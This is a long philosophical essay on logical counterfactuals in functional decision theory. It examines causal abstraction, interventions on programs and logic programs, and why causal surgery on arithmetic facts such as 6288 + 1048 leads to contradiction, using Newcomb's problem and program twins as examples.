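The theory of causal abstraction turns Chalmers's requirement into an exact test. It studies when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated system, and Geiger and colleagues (2025) develop it in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for explaining what happens inside neural networks. A map translates the values of the system's many low-level variables into values of the simple model's few high-level ones. The system realises the simple model if intervening on the system, letting it run and translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention in the simple model.

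Consider a machine that adds two numbers below 100. It adds the units first, and if they come to 10 or more, it puts 5 volts on a wire leading to the part that adds the tens. Otherwise the wire stays at 0 volts. The simple model has a variable for the carry and two equations:

- Carry = 1 if the units add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise.
- Sum = 10 × (first tens digit + second tens digit + Carry) + the last digit of the units' total.

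For 27 + 15, the units digits add up to 12, so Carry is 1 and Sum is 10 × (2 + 1 + 1) + 2 = 42. If we hold the wire at 0 volts while the machine runs, it adds only 2 and 1 in the tens column and displays 32. Setting Carry to 0 in the equations also gives 10 × (2 + 1 + 0) + 2 = 32. If the two results agree for all 10,000 pairs of numbers and both settings of the wire, we can say that the wire realises Carry.

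A second machine stores all 10,000 answers in a table and has a lamp that lights up whenever there would be a carry. It gives the same sums, and the lamp is always on when the wire in the first machine is live. But if we switch off the lamp during 27 + 15, the machine still displays 42, whereas the equations give 32, so the lamp does not realise Carry. The distinction between an algorithm and a function therefore has a physical meaning, because the two machines compute the same function but only the first uses a carry.

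For a single machine, causal abstraction justifies statements such as "if the carry had been 0, this machine would have displayed 32". It can also justify setting the final result. If we force the register that holds the answer to 43, the display shows 43, as the simple model predicts. But tampering with one machine doesn't affect a second adder in Tokyo or the sum itself.

We could try to intervene on the function by modeling both adders with a single variable, Sum, that represents both registers. Setting Sum to 43 would mean forcing both registers to 43. This model passes the test as long as we allow only interventions that keep the registers equal. If someone changes the Tokyo register alone, Sum has no value, because the map doesn't assign one to unequal registers. A shared node is therefore legitimate relative to a restricted set of interventions. The restriction needs a justification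 from outside the machines, since we can easily change one without the other.

We would also have to decide which registers to include. We would need to know whether a predictor's rough model of Ada belongs on the list, which is what we were supposed to learn from the graph. Listing registers also wouldn't settle whether 42 − 15 would still have been 27 if 27 + 15 had been 43. The commuting test compares a model with a physical system, but this question is about how one mathematical fact depends on another.

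### Supposing that one had a different algorithm

Some philosophers would avoid the problem by choosing a supposition that could have been true. Schwarz asks why an agent should not suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". Some possible agents do choose A, so the supposition is contingent (it could have been true or false). Such agents may not follow functional decision theory, but Schwarz doesn't see why that should matter. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't say why they instead treat the agent as certain that she follows their theory and keep this fixed in everything she imagines.

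Kocurek, who favours causal decision theory, traces the issue to an ambiguity in the phrase "my algorithm". Although the number of planets is eight, "if the number of planets had been seven" describes a possible solar system, while "if eight had been seven" describes nothing possible. Similarly, "if my algorithm had returned A" may be about whichever algorithm I would then have had (the *de dicto* reading) or about the particular function I actually use (the *de re* reading). Only the *de re* reading produces a counterpossible.

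According to Kocurek, the contingent reading is arguably enough to produce the verdicts that functional decision theorists want in Newcomb's problem and the lesion case. It also suits most people better, because they don't know which function describes their decision-making. A supposition about one particular function matters to an agent only if she is certain that the function is hers.

He also states a condition, Counterfactual Robustness, under which the two readings give the same results:

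P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmax δ̂(Δ, x) = a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ argmax δ(Δ, x) = a) = 1

The symbol δ always refers to the algorithm the agent actually has, and δ̂ refers to whichever algorithm she has in the situation under consideration. Δ is her decision problem, x ranges over her options, and "argmax" picks the option the algorithm gives the highest value. The double bar means "on the supposition that". The condition requires the agent to be certain that she would still have her actual algorithm, whether she supposes that δ̂ would pick *a* or that δ would.

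The two readings then coincide. Suppose whichever algorithm she has picks *a*. By the condition, that algorithm is certain to be her actual one, so her actual algorithm also picks *a*. Conversely, suppose her actual algorithm picks *a*. It is certain to be the one she has, so whichever algorithm she has picks *a*. Each supposition guarantees the other, and Kocurek assumes that two such suppositions give every other statement the same probability. He also assumes that whatever one supposes is certain on that supposition, that equals can be substituted for equals, and that the resulting probabilities obey the usual laws, which Schwarz disputes.

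Counterfactual Robustness is a strong condition. When an agent who meets it supposes that she chooses differently, she imagines her algorithm returning an impossible output instead of imagining that she has a different algorithm. Kocurek thinks that few people meet the condition, except perhaps after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, or because some argument has convinced them that they would follow a certain theory whatever it recommended. He finds it more plausible that artificial agents meet it if they can read their own source code. But an agent that reads its code learns only which algorithm it has. A person who is certain that it is raining can still ask what she would have done on a dry day. Ada can likewise know her program and still ask what would have happened if she had run another, so she needs a further reason to hold the program fixed.

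### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares use a variant of their theory, FDT′, to argue that switching to a different function does not help. An FDT′ agent, whose actual decision function is *d*, works out how much utility she would get if she implemented each of a set of other functions instead, and then imitates the best one. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has predicted the output of *d*, so if the agent only imagines having another function *f*, the prediction no longer corresponds to her choice. To restore the correspondence, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as though *d* behaved like *f*. She must then ask, once again, what would follow if *d* behaved differently from how it does.

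The argument works if the agent imagines switching functions after the prediction, but it is less convincing if she imagines that she had the other function all along. Suppose the predictor scanned Fiona's brain last week. If Fiona had already been a different kind of agent then, the scan would have shown it and the prediction would have been different. This is an ordinary causal claim about a possible past, and it doesn't require supposing that *d* returns the wrong output. If the predictor examined the agent, Schwarz's supposition seems to give the correspondence that Yudkowsky and Soares want.

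The twins are a harder case, and Kocurek does not include them among his examples. If Ada had run a different program, Cleo would still have run the same one, since Cleo's team never saw Ada's code. Ada would therefore defect against Cleo. Whether Bea changes too depends on where Ada imagines the change. Bea changes if Ada imagines a different master file, from which both machines received their code, but not if she imagines different code on her own machine only. The contingent supposition follows the causal history of the program, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a dependence that also holds between systems with no common history.

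An intervention on the program must also specify which program replaces Ada's. Many programs would cooperate in this dilemma but differ in how they behave elsewhere. Ada could imagine her own program with one line added for the present problem, or an entirely different program that is generous in general. These two suppositions can lead to different payoffs if another player's behaviour depends on what Ada would do in some other situation.

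### A node for the decision rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the agent's way of deciding its own node. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other direct causes. The mechanism of the decision D is the decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from D̃ to both the decision and the mechanism of the prediction, much like the arrows from Fiona's node.

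A causal decision theorist sets the act D, which cuts the arrow from the decision rule D̃. In MacDermott and colleagues' account, a functional decision theorist instead sets D̃, choosing the rule with the highest expected utility, E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]. This intervention sets the agent's response to every possible observation, whereas the one in equation 4 sets only the output for the current observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they also prefer to choose among whole policies, though this makes no difference in the problems they discuss.

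The rule node also prevents a causal loop. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, so that the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. The prediction then influences her act. If the prediction also depended on the act, the arrows would form a loop, and an agent who took one box only when she saw no million would falsify every prediction. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making the prediction depend on her rule, in this case on what she would do if she saw a full box.

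In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who set the rule D̃ instead of the decision D would take only box B, and setting the rule requires only physical causation. The twin dilemma is different, according to MacDermott and colleagues, because D̃ can be read in two ways there. If D̃ is the physical result of compiling the source code, that is, translating it into instructions for one machine, then changing D̃ changes only Ada's rule, and she defects. If D̃ is what the code compiles to wherever anyone compiles it, then changing D̃ also changes Bea's rule, and Ada cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues call this second target a logical variable.

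On the physical reading, an experimenter could in principle measure an intervention's effects by assigning decision rules at random to similar agents and recording how they fare. On the logical reading, MacDermott and colleagues say that we can often picture the result but cannot yet say, even in principle, how to learn it from observation and experiment. They conclude that learning it would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

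To avoid this, they suggest that an agent could condition on her decision rule instead of setting it, which needs only ordinary probabilities. They think this would probably be an adequate substitute, since it seems to differ from functional decision theory only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the lesion case. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely on that case to distinguish their theory from evidential decision theory, so accepting the substitute would mean giving up part of what they set out to explain.

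Even the logical variable is closer to a program than to a function. If Ada's source code compiled differently everywhere, Bea would change, but Cleo's source code is different, and the supposition doesn't determine how it would compile. Linking Ada's code to Cleo's choice requires either a single node for the function both programs compute or an arrow from one program's output to the other's.

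## Intervening on a variable inside a running program

When someone writes out a whole situation as a single program, the text of the program determines what depends on what. Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021), in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, note that ordinary causal graphs are equivalent to straight-line programs, which carry out a fixed list of steps without loops or branches. The barometer example becomes a program of three lines:

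```
pressure = "low" with probability 0.2, otherwise "normal"
needle   = pressure
storm    = true with probability 0.8 if pressure is "low", otherwise 0.1
```

Each assignment acts as a structural equation. If we replace the second line with `needle = "low"` and run the program, the probability of a storm is still 0.24.

Most programs also have loops and branches and may write to one variable many times, so replacing a single line is not enough. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines an intervention for any program. The intervention turns the program's code into new code that sets the chosen variable at the start, then ignores every later instruction to change it and carries out all the others.

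Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, contrast this with structural equations, where one changes an equation and looks for values that solve the new system. Here one changes the program and runs it, which can give a different answer. In their example, Bea and Cam would each help their neighbour Alf if he were in trouble, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. Every variable starts at 0:

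```
if alf_in_trouble = 1 and cam_goes = 0 then bea_intends := 1
if alf_in_trouble = 1 and bea_goes = 0 then cam_intends := 1
bea_goes := bea_intends
cam_goes := cam_intends
```

If we set alf_in_trouble to 1, both neighbours form the intention before either has left, and both go. If we also hold bea_goes at 1 from the start, Cam stays at home. Holding bea_goes at the value it would have reached anyway therefore changes Cam's behaviour. This can't happen with structural equations, because the old solution also solves the new system.

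An agent using such a program could set its act to the one it will in fact choose and still forecast the wrong result. Ibeling and Icard point out that the anomaly disappears if each variable is labeled with a time. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) instead considers only programs in which holding a variable at its actual value changes nothing. According to *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020), programs match structural causal models if they have this property, reach an answer under every intervention, and have no chains of influence that go back forever.

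### Newcomb's problem as a program

A version of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor fits in a few lines:

```
agent():
    return "two"

prediction = agent()
box_b      = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
act        = agent()
payoff     = box_b if act == "one" else box_b + 1000
```

The predictor calls agent(), gets "two" and leaves box B empty. The program then calls agent() again to determine the act, and the payoff is $1,000.

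Suppose we override only the final act, setting it to "one" whatever agent() returns. The prediction is still "two" and box B is still empty, so the payoff is $0. If we instead replace the body of agent() with return "one", both calls return "one", the box is full and the payoff is $1,000,000.

A causal decision theorist overrides the act, compares $0 with $1,000 and takes both boxes. A functional decision theorist changes what agent() returns, compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes only one. Neither has to imagine false mathematics, because giving a function a new body makes it a different function with the same name. In Kocurek's terms, this is the *de dicto* supposition, which is about whichever algorithm the agent would then have.

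In most programming languages, we would have to edit the program and run it again, because prediction already holds "two" by the time we ask about the payoff. Tavares and colleagues built a language in which we can still ask the question at that point. Suppose a program sets x = 0 and then y = x, and we want to know what y would have been if x had been 1. A language that stores only 0 in y keeps no record that y depends on x. Their language stores the definition of y, together with the definitions it relies on, and computes the value only when it is needed. To answer, it changes the definition of x everywhere it occurs and computes y = 1. Since a variable can also hold a function, we can ask in the same way what the payoff would have been if agent() had returned "one".

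The language can also combine an intervention with evidence. In one of Tavares and colleagues' examples, a player picks 1, the computer draws a number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two are at most 1 apart. He loses, so the number must be 3, 4, 5 or 6. If he had picked 4, he would have won in three of those four cases, so his probability of winning would have been 3/4.

The same reasoning gives an odd result in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an error reverses the prediction in one run out of 100. Before the run, making agent() return "one" gives an expected payoff of $990,000. But if the agent has taken both boxes and found $1,001,000, an error must have occurred. If agent() had returned "one" in that run, the same error would have produced the prediction "two", and the agent would have received nothing.

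### Deleting rules in a logic program

Logic programs are closer to mathematics, because running one means deriving conclusions from rules. Newcomb's problem needs three:

```
predicts_one if agent_one
box_full     if predicts_one
takes_one    if agent_one
```

No rule has agent_one as its conclusion, so it counts as false, and so does every other statement. In *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026) define an intervention on such a program in two steps. The first step deletes every rule that has the chosen statement as its conclusion. The second adds the statement as a fact if the intervention is meant to make it true. The deletion is needed because adding facts can never make a statement false.

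If we force takes_one, we delete the third rule, and the box stays empty. If we force agent_one, there is nothing to delete, and all three conclusions follow, including box_full. These are the same two results as before.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper work with ProbLog, a language that attaches probabilities to a logic program's basic facts. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (Habib, Belle and He, 2026) presents an automated way to answer counterfactual questions in ProbLog. The method deletes the rules that conclude the chosen statement, redirects every rule that uses the statement to a fixed copy, and gives that copy the desired value. An older method duplicates the whole program, using one half for what happened and the other for what would have happened. On randomly generated test programs, the new method took about 65% as long as the older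 one. Habib and colleagues prove that the new method gives the same answers as the corresponding structural causal model, provided that the basic facts always determine a unique truth value for every other statement. A program without loops meets this condition.

### Loops

Programs with loops may not meet this condition. In an example from *Logic Programming Semantics for Causal Processes* (Weitkämper 2026), each of two neighbouring houses burns if the other burns. The rules allow both houses to burn or neither. If we treat the rules as instructions for updating the houses step by step, the result depends on the starting state. If both houses burn at first, they keep burning, but if only one does, the fire alternates between the houses forever.

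Newcomb's problem contains a loop if the agent tries to predict the predictor. If agent() calls predictor() and predictor() calls agent(), neither call ever returns. If we instead treat the two functions as equations, they have two solutions when the agent does whatever the predictor expects, and none when it does the opposite. Replacing the body of agent() with a fixed answer breaks the loop, so the agent could compare its options even though its actual program never reaches a choice. Intervening on something outside the loop, such as the amount in box A, would leave the loop running.

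In a logic program, a loop can also let an intervention affect something upstream. Rückschloß and Weitkämper describe two people at home when the doorbell rings. Anna hears it with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and each answers the door if they hear the bell and the other does not answer. When both hear it, either may answer. Under the standard interpretation of such programs, all the outcomes the rules allow are equally likely, so Anna answers with probability 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12.

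We now add a rule that if Anna answers, she gives a chocolate bar to the two callers, Martina and Lukas, and exactly one of them eats it. When both Anna and Kilian hear the bell, the rules now allow three outcomes, and Anna answers in two of them. Her overall probability of answering rises to 1/2. If we then intervene so that Martina eats no chocolate, that probability falls back to 5/12, although who eats the chocolate should not affect who answers the door.

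Rückschloß and Weitkämper avoid this problem by settling each group of mutually dependent statements before anything downstream of it, which keeps Anna's probability at 5/12 throughout. They also prove that ProbLog programs don't have it if no loop passes through a "not".

There may be no general way to find a program's causal structure, even when that structure is definite. Icard counts one variable as a direct cause of another if changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed. A computer can search for a pair of interventions that shows such an influence, but if it has found none so far, it may not have searched for long enough. Icard proves that no procedure can determine in every case whether one variable is a direct cause of another. Ibeling and Icard similarly prove that no procedure can always determine whether a program would finish with a given result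 after an intervention.

### Equivalent programs with different variables

The Newcomb program has no loops and its arrows are obvious, but the result of intervening on it still depends on how it was written. Suppose a different programmer writes the predictor without copying agent(). Her function, forecast(), returns "two" on the grounds that both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than box B alone. A short proof shows that forecast() and agent() give the same output. But if we replace the body of agent() so that it returns "one", forecast() still returns "two", so box B is empty and the payoff is $0. Cleo raised the same problem for Ada in the twin dilemma.

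Compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, often rewrite it to run faster, and this can also change what an intervention does. A compiler might make any of these changes to the original Newcomb program:

- Inlining replaces each call to agent() with the function's body, leaving prediction = "two" and act = "two".
- Caching stores the result of the first call and uses it again. If the compiler then merges the prediction and the act into one variable, setting the act also sets the prediction.
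- Constant folding does calculations in advance when their inputs are already known, which reduces the program to payoff = 1000.

All these versions give a payoff of $1,000 when nobody intervenes, but they respond differently to the two interventions:

| Version of the program | Payoff if we set the act to "one" | Payoff if we make agent() return "one" |
|---|---|---|
| As first written | $0 | $1,000,000 |
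| Predictor uses forecast() | $0 | $0 |
| Calls inlined | $0 | There is no agent() to replace |
| Prediction and act merged | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Constants folded | There is no act to set | There is no agent() to replace |

In the merged version, even an agent who sets only the act should take one box. Whether causal and functional decision theorists disagree about what to do would therefore depend on the compiler's optimisation settings.

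Tavares and colleagues prove more generally that code that is equivalent in ordinary use can respond differently to interventions. They give two pieces of code that behave identically inside every larger program that does not use their "do" operator. Both take a function f and return a constant function whose value is f(0), but the second passes f(0) through an extra variable. They then write a program with "do" that returns 1 if it contains the first piece and 0 if it contains the second.

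They also acknowledge that their operator can set only named values. In the expression 2*(x + 2), it cannot set the value of x + 2 unless a programmer first gives that value its own variable. ChiRho, another language for causal models, requires programmers to choose explicitly where a program allows interventions. *Typed abstractions for causal probabilistic programming* calls these places "intervention points". Marking them means that interventions do not depend on how the code happens to be laid out, but programmers still have to decide where to put the marks.

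### States that no input could produce

An intervention can also put a program into a state it would never reach by itself. The program about Alf's neighbours ends by copying each person's intention into what she does, so Bea goes exactly when she intends to, whatever the starting values. If Alf is not in trouble and we hold bea_goes at 1, the program ends with Bea going to help without intending to.

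This is not an objection to interventions in general, since moving a barometer's needle by hand also produces a reading that the air pressure would not. However, a program may contain instructions for a state that it never reaches in an ordinary run. Suppose the Newcomb program that uses forecast() also has a safety check, which stops the run with an error message if agent() and forecast() disagree. They provably agree, so the check never stops an ordinary run. If we make agent() return "one", the two disagree, and the check stops the program before anyone is paid.

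Icard's definition implies that the program would have stopped with an error, but a functional decision theorist wants to know what would have been in the box. We could disable the check, but the definition provides no rule for deciding which parts of a program to disable. An agent faces the same difficulty if it supposes that its function has a different output and then calculates the actual one.

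### Whether computational causality solves the problem

Some critics of functional decision theory say that the problem becomes trivial if we ask about computational causality instead of logical causality, and that the theory's supporters mostly ignore this option. They are right that this makes the question much clearer. Once we have the code and have chosen a variable, Icard's definition specifies exactly what to run, even if we can't always predict whether the run will end.

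But this defines dependence only within a particular program, and two programs for the same calculation can differ. In the long addition, one program might compute the digit from the carry, while another computes the carry from the digit. If we set the digit to 7, the carry stays at 1 in the first program and becomes 0 in the second.

Icard acknowledges this freedom. One of his programs first chooses how many students sit an exam and then decides whether each one brought a pencil. He says he could instead have made the number of students depend on the individual students. He also says that his framework blurs the distinction between causal and other kinds of dependence. It can represent "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" in the same way as "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken". A program can therefore contain logical dependencies, but only those its author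 wrote into it.

This is enough for some purposes. An engineer who builds a group of agents can have them all call one shared function, and replacing that function then changes what every agent does. This works for Ada and Bea if they run the same file, but not for Cleo or for a predictor who reaches the agent's answer by her own reasoning. Humans are harder still, because a brain has no source code to edit.

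Treating any two functions with provably equal outputs as one variable would extend the method to this case but give the wrong answer in another. Replacing agent() would then replace forecast() too, and the payoff would be $1,000,000. But the rule would also merge agent() with the predictor who guesses "both boxes" for everyone, since her whole program is prediction = "two". It would then wrongly imply that taking one box would fill box B. Comparing the two programs over a range of inputs, such as different amounts in the boxes, could distinguish them, but someone would have to choose the range, as with Ada and Cleo.

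## Why cutting arrows fails for mathematical facts

An intervention on a program has a definite result because a programmer has chosen the variables and the order of the steps. Nobody made such choices for arithmetic, and 6288 + 1048 equals 7336 whether or not any machine adds the numbers. Suppose an agent tries to apply Pearl's surgery to the sum itself, with do(6288 + 1048 = 7337). She wants the calculators in Paris and Tokyo to show 7337 and everything unrelated to the sum to stay the same.

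### The old answer still follows

When someone pushes the barometer's needle down, we delete the equation Needle = Pressure, and nothing left in the model implies the old reading. The sum has no equation of its own to delete. It follows from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which build every number from 0 by repeatedly taking the successor S, meaning the next number. Two of the axioms define addition:

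- x + 0 = x
- x + S(y) = S(x + y)

Neither mentions 6288 or 1048. Applying the second axiom 1048 times and then the first gives 7336, and the same two axioms give every other sum. If the agent keeps them and adds her supposition, she can reason as follows:

1. 6288 + 1048 = 7336, by the axioms for addition.
2. 6288 + 1048 = 7337, by supposition.
3. 7336 = 7337, because both equal the same sum.
4. 0 = 1. Another axiom makes two numbers equal if their successors are equal, so she can take 1 from both sides, and she does this 7336 times.
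5. 0 ≠ 1, because a further axiom says that 0 is not the successor of any number, and 1 is the successor of 0.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, and in classical logic a contradiction proves every statement. For example, it proves that the Paris calculator is on fire. Since 0 = 1, the statement "0 = 1 or the calculator is on fire" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true half. But 0 ≠ 1, so the calculator must be on fire. The same argument proves that it is not on fire. Even without this argument, the agent could multiply both sides of 0 = 1 by 1,000,000 and conclude that a box with a million dollars in it is empty.

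She might try to change the axioms instead. Deleting the second one would remove almost every sum, so suppose she keeps it with a single exception that makes 6288 + 1048 equal 7337. This is consistent, but it also changes 6288 + 1049, the successor of 6288 + 1048, to 7338. Calculating 1048 + 6288 doesn't use the altered step and still gives 7336, so the order of the numbers now matters.

The side effects also depend on how she wrote the axioms. She could have defined addition by counting up the first number, with S(x) + y = S(x + y). The same exception would then raise 6289 + 1048 and leave 6288 + 1049 unchanged. The two definitions, like the equivalent programs for Newcomb's problem, give identical results until someone intervenes. Some philosophers of explanation have looked for ways to change one number while protecting the rest of arithmetic, but they have to choose which parts to protect.

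For physical events, time helps with that choice. If we imagine the needle moving at noon, we can keep everything before noon as it was. Schwarz points out that we understand suppositions about particular events at particular times fairly well, whereas a function's output has no time or place. Nothing comes before the output in time, so we can't choose what to hold fixed in the same way.

### Facts without settled parents

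Surgery also requires a list of the variable's direct causes, so that we know which arrows to cut. The sum has many proofs, and each suggests a different list. We can add column by column, or add 1000 and then 48, or round 6288 up to 6300, add 1048 to get 7348, and subtract 12. If the agent cuts only the arrows from the columns, the calculation that rounds to 6300 still gives 7336.

What counts as downstream can also depend on which proof is used. One proof that the sum is even starts from its value, 7336, and looks at the last digit. Evenness then depends on the sum, so setting the sum to 7337 makes it odd. But the sum can also be proved even without adding, because both numbers are even. Evenness then depends on the two numbers, which have not changed, so the sum would still be even despite ending in 7.

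Equivalent statements are a worse problem, because each is a reason for the other. We can prove 7336 − 1048 = 6288 from 6288 + 1048 = 7336, and the reverse. Every theorem implies every other theorem, since a theorem follows from the axioms whatever else we assume. So if arrows stand for entailment, each theorem has an arrow to all the others.

A critic objected to Yudkowsky that a causal graph of mathematical facts would be full of cycles, that it would be infinite for most interesting theories, and that nobody has a satisfactory definition of intervention for it. Yudkowsky replied with the argument about the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune, that Pearl's account has to include logical uncertainty on purely epistemic grounds. This supports adding a node for a product, but it doesn't put one theorem upstream of another.

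A causal model can contain a cycle and still have a unique solution. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern gives the cyclic equations X = Y and Y = −X, where each variable can be −1, 0 or 1. Their only solution is X = Y = 0, and setting either variable determines the other. But he also considers X = Y and Y = X, with values 0 and 1, which have two solutions. If X stands for the truth of 6288 + 1048 = 7336 and Y for the truth of 7336 − 1048 = 6288, these equations allow both statements to be true or both to be false, and setting either one to false makes the other false.

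Halpern mentions that we can make sense of such loops by treating the equations as shorthand for a process in time. For example, rabbit and wolf populations affect each other from one season to the next, and a solution describes a balance they may reach. Theorems do not affect each other over time, although people prove them in some order, and some have shorter proofs than others.

The infinity of mathematics is less of an obstacle than the cycles. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) is about causal models of this size. Halpern also proved that only the variables a causal claim mentions affect whether some acyclic causal model could satisfy it. But even without cycles, the equations of an infinite graph can fail to determine the values of its variables. Suppose we compute each sum from the next one, so that 6288 + 1048 is one less than 6288 + 1049, which is one less than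 6288 + 1050, and so on. There is no first sum to start from, and the equations hold equally well if every sum is one too high.

### A quantity with only one value

Halpern assumes that each causal variable has at least two possible values, and notes that we lose nothing by dropping a variable that has only one. By that standard, 6288 + 1048 does not belong in the model, because its only possible value is 7336. The agent can list 7337 as a second possible value, but she must then say what else would change if the sum were 7337.

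The usual definition of an arrow does not help her. Halpern and Pass (2025), like Icard, draw an arrow from X to Y in *Causality Without Causal Models* if changing X can change Y while everything else stays fixed. To apply this to the sum and the Paris display, we would have to know what the display would show if the sum were different, which is what we wanted to learn from the arrow. With the needle and the storm, we can avoid this circularity by pushing the needle and watching the sky.

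Records of past calculations are no substitute. An ideal reasoner, who knows everything that follows from her beliefs, gives probability 1 to the sum being 7336. For any event A,

P(A | sum = 7336) = P(A),

so the sum tells her nothing about A. P(A | sum = 7337) is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. A million working calculators would give her a million readings of 7336, which fit a graph with arrows from the sum to the displays and a graph with no arrows at all.

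In *Axioms of causal relevance*, Galles and Pearl distinguish informational irrelevance from causal irrelevance. X is informationally irrelevant to Y given Z if learning X would not change our belief in Y once we know Z. X is causally irrelevant to Y given Z if changing X would not affect Y while we hold Z constant. For the ideal reasoner, every mathematical fact is informationally irrelevant to everything. This doesn't settle which facts are causally relevant, but it leaves her without the correlations that people usually use to infer causal structure.

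She can press different keys. If she enters 6288 + 1049, both calculators show 7337, which is evidence that both add. But this changes the question, whereas the intervention is supposed to change the answer to the same question. Someone who has not yet done the sum is in a better position, because her probabilities for its possible values lie between 0 and 1.

### Two names for one number

The expressions 6288 + 1048 and 2 × 3668 name the same number. In a causal graph they would be two nodes, and Pearl's framework lets us set any combination of nodes to any of their values. We could therefore set 6288 + 1048 to 7337 and 2 × 3668 to 7336. Setting a barometer needle and a storm independently is harmless because they are different things, but a single number cannot have two different values.

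If the agent sets only 6288 + 1048, she still needs to know what happens to 2 × 3668. It changes if she has drawn an arrow to it from the sum, but not if the arrow points the other way. Arrows in both directions would bring back the loop.

If we merge the two nodes because they are provably equal, we must also merge the numeral 7336 with them, since it is another name for the same number. Setting the merged node to 7337 then sets 7336 to 7337, which returns the agent to step 3 of the contradiction.

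Merging is even more drastic for statements, because all theorems are provably equivalent. "6288 + 1048 = 7336" would share a node with Fermat's last theorem. The graph would have one node for everything the axioms prove, one for everything they refute, and others only for statements they leave undecided. An agent who imagined her decision function returning something else would have to imagine every theorem false. Provable equality is therefore too loose a standard of sameness. She needs one that avoids this but still lets Ada and Cleo share a node.

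### Testing provability against the causal axioms

Even without a graph, we can check whether a proposed account of mathematical dependence follows the rules of ordinary causal reasoning. Galles and Pearl introduced three such rules. Let Yₓ = y mean that Y would be y if we set X to x, and let a longer subscript mean that we set two variables at once.

- **Composition:** Wₓ = w → (Yₓ∧w = y ↔ Yₓ = y). If setting X to x would give W the value w anyway, also holding W at w makes no difference to Y.
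- **Effectiveness:** Xₓ = x. If we set X to x, X has the value x.
- **Reversibility:** (Yₓ∧w = y and Wₓ∧y = w) → Yₓ = y. Suppose that, with X at x, setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w. Then Y would already equal y with X at x alone.

The program about Alf's neighbours broke composition, because holding Bea's behaviour at the value it would have had anyway changed what Cam did. Halpern (2011) adds in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* that Y and W must be different variables in the reversibility rule. Otherwise, the rule would imply that Y already has any value we could set it to.

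Halpern also shows that reversibility can fail in Lewis's theory of closest possible worlds. In his example, three variables are all 0. In the closest world where the first variable is 1, the second and third are still 0. In the next closest, all three are 1. So if the first variable were set to 1, the second and third would stay at 0, but if either of those were also set to 1, both would be 1.

*Provability Counterfactuals vs Three Axioms of Galles and Pearl* (2015), a blog post, applies the three rules to a simple account of logical counterfactuals. On this account, "if x were true, y would be true" holds when Peano arithmetic proves that x implies y. The post writes this as □(x → y), where □ means "it is provable that". Here x and y stand for statements instead of values of variables.

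Effectiveness becomes □(x → x), which always holds. Composition becomes

□(x → w) → (□((x ∧ w) → y) ↔ □(x → y)),

and this always holds too, since assuming w adds nothing if x already implies it. Reversibility becomes

(□((x ∧ w) → y) ∧ □((x ∧ y) → w)) → □(x → y),

and this can fail. The case that causes trouble is the one where x is true and both w and y are false, because it satisfies both implications in the premises and violates the one in the conclusion. A proof that x implies at least one of y and w would exclude this case. The post presents the existence of such a proof as exactly the condition for reversibility. That is right when both premises hold, but if either premise fails, reversibility is trivially true.

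For a counterexample, let x be 0 = 0, and let w and y be two provably equivalent statements that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. Each follows from the other but neither follows from x, so w and y again form a loop with two solutions. A commenter suggested that this might be a feature, because a loop can have more than one stable state. The post's author agreed that losing reversibility seems less serious than losing either of the other rules.

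The altered sum passes all three tests, which shows that the tests are weak. Peano arithmetic refutes 6288 + 1048 = 7337, so it proves that this statement implies anything. Every formula of the form □(x → y) with this statement as x is therefore true, and the rules hold trivially. But on this account, if the sum were 7337, the program in the Paris calculator would output 7337, and it would also output 7336 and 5.

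A fourth rule, which Halpern calls equality, fails. It says that if X would have the value x after an intervention, X would not also have a different value. The post does not test this rule, and its translation has no variables with values to which the rule could apply. Its author flags the missing variables as a possible weakness. Halpern also identifies a related assumption that Galles and Pearl left unstated, that setting a variable never makes a contradiction true, which he writes as ¬[X = x]false. Any test of an account of logical counterfactuals against Galles and Pearl's rules should include both additions.

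### Whether the agent's probabilities survive

Suppose the agent reasons with probabilities instead of proofs. Let P* be her probabilities on the supposition that the sum is 7337. Schwarz assumes that she remains certain of the Peano axioms, since "all bets are off" if she starts to wonder whether 0 = 1. The axioms entail that the sum is 7336, and the laws of probability require her to be certain of whatever follows from her certainties, so P*(sum = 7336) = 1. But P*(sum = 7337) = 1 by supposition. The sum can't be both, so the two probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 2.

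Expected utilities would then be useless. For example, if a ticket pays $100 when the sum is even and nothing when it is odd, the agent is certain both that it wins and that it loses, so she values it at both $100 and $0. If she instead assigns probability 0 to the sum being 7336, she can price the ticket, but she is then certain of the axioms without being certain of what they entail, which violates classical probability.

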